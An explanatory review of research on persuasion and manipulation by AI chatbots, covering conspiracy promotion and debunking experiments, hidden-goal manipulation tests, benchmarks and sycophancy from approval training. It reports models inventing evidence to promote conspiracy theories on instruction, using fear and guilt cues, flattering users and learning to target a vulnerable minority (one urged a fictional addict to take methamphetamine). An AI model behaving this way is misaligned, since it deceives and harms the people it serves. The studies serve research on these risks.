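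Liu and colleagues proposed a different cause, confident language. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than human persuaders did, and persuaders who used more of them had more success. In the contest with experts, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than people, and adjusting for them did not reduce the AI's lead. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question in the quiz experiment while people wrote 14, so the link between confident wording and success may reflect some other advantage of its longer messages.

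### Training, instructions and size

AI systems differ in persuasiveness, and developers can change how persuasive a system is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) describes three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and measured persuasion on a 100-point scale. The table lists the main gains in persuasiveness.

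| Change | Gain in points (95% interval where given) |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
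| Personalisation | 0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |

Size helped most clearly when the researchers gave all the models the same post-training. Among commercial models, which each company post-trains in its own way, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, although outside estimates put both at a much larger scale. It also beat the August 2024 version, which had about the same scale, by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI has not published exactly how it trained the two versions, so outsiders can't tell which change made the difference.

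The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. First, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations, which brought no significant gain. Second, they used more than 56,000 conversations to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method did less for commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

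Instructions made a similar difference. The researchers compared eight, including a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Two methods that human campaigners value, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain request. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values. In deep canvassing, the persuader asks open questions and exchanges personal experiences. This does not show that either method fails when people use it, since a model has no personal experiences to exchange.

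The claim-density account has some support beyond correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the instruction to use facts, and it increased both the number of claims and the amount of persuasion. With the newer GPT-4o, for example, it produced more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. But the instruction could also have changed the conversations' tone and structure. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

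Chen and colleagues then tested the same instruction on newer models and two American issues, and found no overall benefit. With GPT-4.1, the share of people persuaded was 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it. Claude and Grok did slightly better with it. The experiments differed in models, country, issues and outcome measure, so the reason for the different results is uncertain. A model that already argues from facts may gain little from being told to, but that would not explain why GPT-4.1 did worse. In the contest with experts, every AI system trying to change an opinion was instructed to use information. If the instruction weakened some of those models, their lead over people could have been larger without it.

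*Levers* estimates that a system with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, personalisation and training would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. The average condition in its experiments moved opinions by 9.4 points.

### Personalisation

Many warnings about AI persuasion have concerned messages tailored to what a system knows about each person. The debate experiment with GPT-4 seemed to confirm them, because the model beat human opponents only when it had personal data. Salvi and colleagues originally also stated that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) explained in *Author Correction* that this statement resulted from a calculation error. The corrected comparison has a P value of 0.07, slightly above the usual significance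 threshold of 0.05.

Personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by an estimated 49%, a large effect, but the interval runs from −3% to 128%, so the experiment is consistent with both no benefit and a very large one. It had only 150 debates of each of the four kinds. GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but the experiment does not show that the data was the reason.

The much larger Levers experiments measured the effect of personalisation more precisely. The researchers personalised conversations by putting the participant's initial rating and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with such information, or having a reward model use it to choose replies. Some versions also included age, gender, political party and other details. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

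Personal data may add little because a conversation already reveals so much. A person who objects that a policy would cost too much has told the system what to address, which is more useful than knowing that she is 45 and votes Conservative. A single advertisement cannot adjust to her objections, so data about its audience might matter more. The experiments tested only short profiles and opinions about public policy. They did not test a system that used years of someone's messages to sell her something, or one that had data on which of her friends she trusted.

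### The conditions of the contest

The AI's lead over human experts came from typed conversation, which suits its main advantage, speed. A debater who takes 95 seconds to write 54 words produces about 34 words a minute. People speak at about 150 words a minute, and an AI system that talks aloud cannot go much faster than its listener can follow. The gap in speed should therefore be far smaller on the telephone or at a front door. An AI system could still fit more facts into each spoken minute, and its voice might make it more or less persuasive, so the typed results do not show whether AI systems or human experts would be more persuasive in speech.

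The interface also prevented the human persuaders from pasting in prepared passages or starting to write while they waited for a reply. This made the contest a fair test of live conversation, but slower than much real correspondence. A campaign worker who answers messages all day can keep a file of good answers to common objections. She can also ask an AI system to draft her replies, and then the useful comparison is between campaigns with and without AI.

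The persuader and persuadee were strangers, and the persuadee heard only one side. In a referendum, a voter who has just read 37 claims for one option may soon get claims for the other from a neighbour, a newspaper or another chatbot. Unlike someone at home, the persuadees were also paid, which gave them a reason to read long replies. The AI's advantage depended on that reading, because it did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to replies that took only a few seconds to read.

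## Whether greater persuasive power favours the truth

In the contest with experts, the AI systems argued for whichever position the researchers had assigned. A system that can argue well for anything might seem as likely to spread error as knowledge. But there is a hopeful argument that the truth would gain even if every side had one:

1. People respond to evidence, and good evidence moves them more than bad evidence.
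2. True positions have more and better evidence than false ones.
3. A stronger persuader finds and presents more of the evidence on its side.
4. So if persuaders on all sides become stronger, beliefs will move towards the truth.

Suppose two neighbours go to court over a strip of land, and one of them has the deed in a box in the attic. If both lawyers are poor, the deed may never be found, and the judge may side with whoever sounds more confident. Two excellent lawyers will search everywhere, but only one of them has a deed to find, so improving both equally helps the rightful owner. The argument fails if the other lawyer can forge a deed that the judge can't tell from a real one, so it must assume that persuaders do not invent evidence or that listeners notice when they do. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example meets this condition because the law requires him to report his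 results in full.

### Evidence against conspiracy theories

Much of the hope that greater persuasive power favours the truth comes from two experiments in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Psychologists had often explained belief in conspiracy theories as meeting needs, such as a desire for control, which would make facts nearly useless against it. The researchers suspected that earlier rebuttals had failed because they were too general. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds lasting about eight minutes in total. A control group chatted with the model about a neutral subject, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

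On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in the theory fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers questioned the first group again two months later and found no significant return towards the old belief. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

These figures come from the original article, which later needed correction. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the public dataset contained extra rows and the analysis did not apply the screening rules consistently. In September 2026 the researchers released a corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, in which the main analyses cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20% of the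 starting belief. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

The psychologist Robbie Sutton raises a different objection in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, and Sutton thinks the longings that led them to it remain. In the first experiment, 27% of those who talked to the model about their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale. But the first premise requires only that evidence shifts people's beliefs, and it shifted these participants' beliefs a good deal.

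Other research on corrections gives the premise mixed support. PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a meta-analysis that found examining specific dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. But an earlier meta-analysis of 75 studies by Chan and Albarracín found that correcting misinformation about science had an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) defend their analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

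The second premise, that true positions have better evidence, is harder to test. About 1.2% of participants in the 2024 experiments named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The model had the same instructions to argue against it, but belief did not fall significantly, which is what the hopeful argument predicts. However, this result comes from about 26 people, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

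The premise looks especially doubtful just after an event, when nobody has many facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the researchers recruited 1,514 Americans with conspiratorial beliefs about either the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. The chatbot lowered belief in these theories too. It was instructed to question people's reasoning and to admit when it had too little information to draw a conclusion. It may therefore have helped by making people less certain, which requires little evidence for a rival account.

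### Arguing for and against the same theory

Testing whether the truth has an advantage requires comparing a model that argues against false theories with one that argues for them, because the two might be equally persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued against the theory ("debunking") or for it ("bunking"). Everyone began with a belief between 25 and 75 out of 100, so the two groups were equally open to persuasion. A separate automated check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

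Neither experiment detected an average advantage for debunking over bunking. The first used a version of GPT-4o retrained to remove its safeguards, with instructions that allowed it to invent evidence. Bunking raised belief by 13.6 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with its safeguards. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of bunking conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points, while debunking lowered it by 12.9. About 23% of the claims it made for the theories were false, compared with 4.5% of those it made against them.

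Debunking did produce more large changes. In the first experiment it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for bunking. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds by a lot. But part of the difference could come from the limits of the scale. Anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, and anyone who started below 40 could not fall by that much. Since participants started at 55 on average, above the midpoint, more of them probably lacked room to rise than to fall.

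The fourth experiment used newer models from four companies and again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
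| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite being instructed to promote it, so belief fell. The other three models mostly followed the instruction and were about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them, with some variation. When they argued against a theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Of these three, Claude made the fewest false claims when promoting a theory and raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Claude's result shows that a persuader can promote a false theory without lying constantly.

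### Whether listeners notice false claims

Greater persuasive power could still favour the truth if listeners could recognise invented evidence, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that few can. It compares the share of each persuader's claims that were inaccurate with persuadees' ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, which means the two shared only a quarter of one percent of their variation, so the ratings contained almost no information about accuracy. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with persuadees' feeling that they had learned a lot.

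Inaccurate claims also seem to have persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in the groups' average effects, while the total number of claims explained 89%. If false claims had contributed nothing, leaving them out should have improved the prediction. These are again only correlations, and persuaders might have made more false claims on particular issues or with particular listeners.

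Listeners may struggle to spot false claims because an invented figure for the cost of a policy looks just like a real one, and checking it means leaving the conversation. People can do better when they already know the answer, which is how some of Liu and colleagues' quiz takers learned to trust Claude less. But they lack that defence on subjects they know little about, where they most need it.

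Participants in the first two conspiracy experiments rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. In Costello and colleagues' analysis of all four experiments, however, the debunking models received higher ratings, so it is unclear which kind of conversation people preferred. The differences were modest either way, and the misleading models still persuaded people.

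### The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy

If listeners do not penalise false claims, making a model more persuasive may also make it less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that where post-training and instructions made models more persuasive, they also systematically made them less accurate. The researchers used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from their experiments.

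Both methods could make a model less accurate. The reward model picked the most persuasive draft, so it did not favour a true claim over an equally convincing false one. The instruction to use facts and evidence called for many claims, perhaps more than the model could supply accurately. Suppose such an instruction takes a model from 10 claims at 90% accuracy to 25 claims at 70%. The listener then hears 17 or 18 true claims instead of nine, but she can rely less on each claim, because seven or eight of the 25 are false instead of one of the 10.

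This undermines the second premise of the hopeful argument. A true position may have more real evidence, but a persuader willing to invent evidence can always produce more. This matters even if false claims are only about as persuasive as true ones, as long as they are easier to supply.

The trade-off is not inevitable, however. In the contest with experts, some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Human campaigners also make plenty of selective or misleading arguments. A persuasive system that is right 80% of the time would improve on a campaign leaflet that is right 60% of the time, but it would do harm if it replaced a careful encyclopedia.

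### Instructing a model to be accurate

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues repeated the second but told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, instead of permitting it to invent evidence. Among the claims it made for the theories, the false share fell from about 23% to 6%. Bunking now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0.

Some of that drop came from the about 15% of bunking conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But the instruction also made the model less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, with 64% of the effect it had in the second experiment.

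The researchers recruited participants for the two experiments separately, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average, so this comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment. Still, debunking worked about equally well in both experiments, and age did not reliably predict who changed their mind, so a difference between the samples is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

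The 4.6 points that remained show the limit of checking facts one by one. Paltering is misleading people with true statements, such as describing real crashes to put a traveller off flying. Even without the accuracy instruction, bunking raised belief by about 11 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. A fact-checker would find few false statements in those conversations, although the conclusion was wrong.

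### Corrections

After each bunking conversation, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant in the second experiment was unsure whether the government used chemicals in aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence that it did rose from 49% to 99% after the model supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

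These results show that people had not become attached to their new beliefs within a few minutes. But the correction came immediately, nobody could skip it, and the model that wrote it had read the whole conversation and the instructions to mislead. Someone who hears a false rumour about a vaccine may never come across a rebuttal, let alone one that answers the exact version they heard.

The correcting model also always spoke last. Researchers would need to have a misleading model speak after an honest one as well to find out whether the truth wins when both sides have good persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants who had heard the debunking side also received a correction, and their belief in the theory stayed lower. However, the second model was only supposed to rebut false claims, so it did not try to persuade them to believe the theory again.

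### What people were willing to share

The truth had a much clearer advantage in what people said they would post online. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share each. After debunking, the share who would publicly support the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publicly oppose it rose by 22.2. Bunking by Claude or Grok increased support by less than nine points, which could be due to chance, and Gemini made no clear difference. Even when the researchers counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as bunking.

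The difference also appeared among people whose private belief had not moved in the direction the model argued for. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, false beliefs may spread less readily from person to person than true ones, even when an AI system can persuade people of both equally well. The posts were imaginary, though, and a person can act on a private belief without posting it, for instance by voting or refusing a vaccine.

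### Who can give the truth an advantage

Because listeners detect so few false claims, the truth's advantage depends mainly on the people who build and deploy persuasive systems. A developer can train a model to resist instructions to mislead, as GPT-5.2 mostly did. An organisation that uses a model can tell it to be accurate, which did not make GPT-4o less persuasive when it argued against false theories. But a campaign that wants to deceive can leave out that instruction and choose a model that follows instructions to mislead, as three of the four newer models did. It may also be able to remove a model's safeguards with further training, as the researchers' version of GPT-4o shows.

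Even an honest developer and an honest user need an accurate model, because an instruction to be truthful does little about errors that the model treats as facts. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact regularly asked chatbots about claims that it was about to fact-check, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several chatbots, for example, said that an AI-generated image of a damaged aircraft window was real. Some corrected themselves after Full Fact published its article, so their accuracy depended on human fact-checking. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes an audit in which experts rated about half of five chatbots' answers to health questions as problematic. The audit used models from February 2025 and subjects chosen because misinformation about them is common, so the figure does not describe chatbots in general.

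Refusing to promote conspiracy theories depends on the same knowledge. It favours the truth when the theory is false, as most in the experiments were, but it protects the conspirators when the theory is true. In the 1960s, a model that relied on the public record would probably have refused to argue that the CIA was giving people LSD without their knowledge, although the agency was doing so.

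## Manipulation by AI systems, instructed and uninstructed

The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories were following researchers' instructions. A shop or a political campaign could give similar instructions to a system it deploys, and users would usually not see them. But an AI system can also mislead people without being told to. Training that rewards approval can teach it to flatter, and a slant learned in training can affect its answers to ordinary questions. A ban on manipulative instructions would not prevent either problem.

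### Google DeepMind's experiments

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of Google's own models, on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They ran three experiments in each country, one each on public policy, investment and health supplements. Participants first rated their opinion from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments, while the rest discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five turns.

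Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as persuading the participant to favor a policy or a riskier investment fund. For half of the participants, it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques. For the other half, its instructions did not mention these techniques and prohibited deceiving anyone or inventing information.

The researchers measured attempts and results separately. Propensity is the share of the model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, taken from El-Sayed and colleagues' list of persuasive mechanisms. The cues are appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, disparaging an out-group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. Efficacy is how much more often people who talked with Gemini changed their beliefs or behaviour than people who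 read the cards. It measures the effect of all persuasion by Gemini, including any honest arguments.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was not. Gemini still had a hidden goal in the second case, so 8.8% is not the rate for ordinary use. The researchers also generated conversations with simulated users, including some in which Gemini only had to help the user reach a decision. The rate was 1.9% in those, 22.3% when Gemini had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. A company could therefore get some manipulation from a chatbot just by giving it a sales target.

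### Effects on beliefs and spending

Participants also made choices that they thought would cost them money. In the policy experiments, they could give part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180 to a campaign group. In the investment experiments, they could keep an extra sum or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen, with a chance of doubling it or losing half. In the health experiments, they could exchange some of the bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

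The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only participants who began on the side opposite the one the cards or Gemini favoured.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: staked the extra sum | 52% | 60% | 62% |
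| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effect on investment, where it changed both people's beliefs and how they used real money. On policy, it changed beliefs and raised the share of people who signed a petition from 34% to about 40%, but chance could explain the small rise in donations. On health, it had no detectable effect on spending.

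Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. For participants who already leaned towards the fund Gemini favoured, an instruction to manipulate made the odds of markedly strengthening that preference 4.76 times as high. The share who did so roughly tripled, from 17% to 49%.

The cards may partly explain the differences between topics. The health cards looked like reviews by other users and changed more minds than the policy or investment cards, so they were harder for Gemini to beat. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. The researchers suspect that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

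The comparison with cards has a more basic limitation, because the study had no group that talked to an openly persuasive or neutral chatbot. Gemini may have swayed people more than the cards did because people could ask it about the funds and get answers. The experiments show that a model with a hidden goal can change what people believe and do, but not how much of that change came from manipulation.

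### Why more attempts did not bring more success

On policy topics, the model used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but the share of people who changed sides was only about 3.6 percentage points higher, which was not a significant increase (interval roughly −2 to 10). Manipulative techniques may add little to a model's arguments, although the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

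The results on the other subjects were less consistent. On health, instructing Gemini to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, a much larger difference than chance would explain. On investment, the instruction strengthened the preferences of people who already leaned toward the option Gemini was promoting. The researchers counted manipulative cues only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether more frequent manipulation caused these effects.

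Participants were less likely to move toward Gemini's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The appeals to fear and guilt may have put people off, or Gemini may have turned to them when people were already resisting. The researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so a few could be due to chance.

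Responses in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American responses were much closer to each other. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The comparisons combined people who had talked to Gemini with people who had read the cards, and the policies differed between countries, so the results don't show that Indians are easier for an AI system to manipulate. They do show that a safety test on Americans may not predict what happens in India.

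### AI judges and simulated users

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find the cues in tens of thousands of replies, too many to read by hand. On a set of clear examples, the model's judgments matched those of experts about 95% of the time. On a harder set, made up largely of borderline cases, they matched those of ordinary human raters only 57% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. The experts agreed slightly more with the model than with the lay raters, but their agreement with the model was still only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

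People evidently disagree about where a fair warning becomes an appeal to fear. A chatbot might tell a voter that a policy would close her local hospital. Whether this is manipulative depends on how likely the closure is, and a judge that sees only the conversation may be unable to determine that. The difference between 8.8% and 30.3% is more reliable than either figure because the same judge assessed both kinds of conversation.

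Benchmarks, which give many models the same set of tasks, often use simulated users as well. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, such as choosing a pension investment or confiding in someone after a bad day. Each model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weak points, then talked for four turns with GPT-4o playing the user. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, including flattery, fabrication and emotional blackmail.

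Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models. Models with strong general ability often scored high, but GPT-5.4 was an exception. Flattery and excessive empathy were among the most common strategies. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying facts the user had described or stubbornly defending a conclusion after the user had exposed an error in it.

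Instructions affected some models much more than others. DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to create dependence or use emotional blackmail less often when Yue and colleagues told it to respect the user's autonomy, and more often when they told it to pursue a particular outcome. Neither instruction made much difference to how well GPT-5.4's simulated users kept their independence.

These scores are weak evidence of what would happen to people. The judge was told to treat even one superfluous sentence of empathy as possible manipulation and was discouraged from giving zeros. It also read the model's private reasoning, which a real user would not see. After adjustment for how harshly each person marked, the judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.459, so the two sets shared only about a fifth of their variation.

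The apparent harm is even less certain. Simulated users seemed to lose more independence in conversations with higher manipulation scores, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge rated both the manipulation and the loss of independence, and the simulated users had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot touched on a weakness. The benchmark can show which models readily use dubious means to pursue a hidden goal, but finding out whether those means work requires experiments with people.

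### How training for approval produces flattery

A developer who wants a helpful chatbot can also end up with a manipulative one. Helpfulness is hard to measure, so developers often ask users or paid raters which of two replies they prefer. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them, the reward model learns to give higher scores for agreement as well as for accuracy and clarity.

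Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose a chatbot can give an honest reply or a flattering one, and people choose the flattering one 55% of the time. In a common method of training reward models, the difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn higher scores, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best strategy for the chatbot is to flatter with these odds:

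new odds = old odds × e^(0.2/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that originally flattered in 10% of cases would now flatter in about 45%. If the developer halved the penalty, it would flatter in about 86%, even though nearly half of the raters preferred honesty. Real training is more complicated, because a chatbot has far more than two possible replies and may never reach the best strategy. But the example shows how optimisation can turn a small bias in people's ratings into a large bias in the chatbot's replies.

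Researchers call this habit sycophancy. It can become something worse if the chatbot learns to treat users differently. Suppose honest replies win approval from 80% of all users. Encouraging a harmful wish wins approval from only 20% of most users, but from 95% of a susceptible group that makes up 2% of the total. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would win approval just 21.5% of the time, so training would steer it away from that. One that could recognise the susceptible group, and encouraged only them, would score

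0.98 × 80% + 0.02 × 95% = 80.3%

That earns average approval 0.3 points higher than honesty with everyone would, so training favours it. The developer would probably not notice such a small rise, and testing on typical users would reveal nothing wrong.

In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models to win positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. In one conversation, a chatbot told a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the week. The researchers had designed the susceptible users to reward such replies, so the experiment shows that this training can produce manipulation but doesn't measure how often it happens in commercial products.

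### Approval and flattery in real conversations

A milder version of this problem reached the public in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. None of its pre-release tests was designed to detect sycophancy.

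Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues measured how flattery from AI models affects people. They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on such ratings would reinforce the flattery.

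In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues published a study of 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for "disempowerment", in which a chatbot distorts a user's picture of reality, makes value judgements for the user, or leads the user to act against their own values. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's suspicion that her partner is spying on her, based on her account alone. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for disempowerment, but these were more common on personal subjects such as relationships. Because so many people use chatbots, even that rate could affect many people each day.

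Users tended to rate conversations with this potential more favourably than others. Ratings fell when users showed signs of having acted on the chatbot's judgement, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it, but stayed high when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People who don't realise a belief is false have no reason to complain about it, so feedback is least likely to correct the errors that matter most for what people believe. These findings rely on an AI system to classify the conversations, and they mostly concern a risk of harm, since the researchers could not see what users did afterwards.

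### Slanted answers that nobody requested

Flattery follows the user's own opinion, so its errors can differ from person to person, but a latent bias, a slant that comes from a model's training, can push everyone the same way. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans who read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher, as a liberal or as a conservative. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

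Participants then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Mean opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

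Compared with Wikipedia's text, the default summary moved opinion about as far as the deliberately conservative one did, but in the opposite direction. The shift was small, equal to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, whereas the AI systems in the contest with experts moved opinions by about 13 points. Those systems, however, argued for a position in a conversation, while these participants read a short, seemingly neutral text with no announced position to guard against.

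The evidence that the default summary affected opinions is not strong. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, though an effect is harder to detect in smaller groups. They also found that GPT-4o's default summaries of many similar events leaned liberal, but they measured opinions after summaries of only two events, both left-wing protests. Other models may lean differently or hardly at all.

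Wikipedia's account of the strike is also only a point of comparison. If it leaned conservative, a neutral summary would leave readers with more left-leaning opinions than Wikipedia would. The experiment therefore shows that switching from one accurate source to another can change opinions, but it does not show which source is fairer.

A summary can be slanted even when every sentence in it is accurate, because it has to leave most things out. One account of a strike may begin with the workers' wages, and another with the city's fear of disorder. A reader would need to know what was left out to notice the slant.

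Developers can also create a slant deliberately. In 2025, xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok to permit "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts. People noticed those posts at once, but a change that only altered which facts a chatbot mentioned first would be much harder to detect, and outsiders might not be able to tell whether anyone had intended it.

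In a press release, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell hypothesizes that such modest effects "could compound" for people who often use chatbots to look up facts. A hundred slanted answers might gradually change someone's politics, but a second slanted account of the same strike may add little to the first, and people also read and hear other things between answers.

### Warmth, memory and repeated contact

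Nearly all the experiments so far have lasted minutes, but some people talk to the same chatbot for months. The chatbot might gain influence over them by being warm, remembering what they have told it, or becoming familiar. Researchers have tested only parts of this idea.

PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic* describes research by Lujain Ibrahim of the Oxford Internet Institute and her colleagues, who retrained five models to sound warmer and found that they became less accurate. A preprint of the research reported that the warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. People looking for comfort may therefore get less reliable answers.

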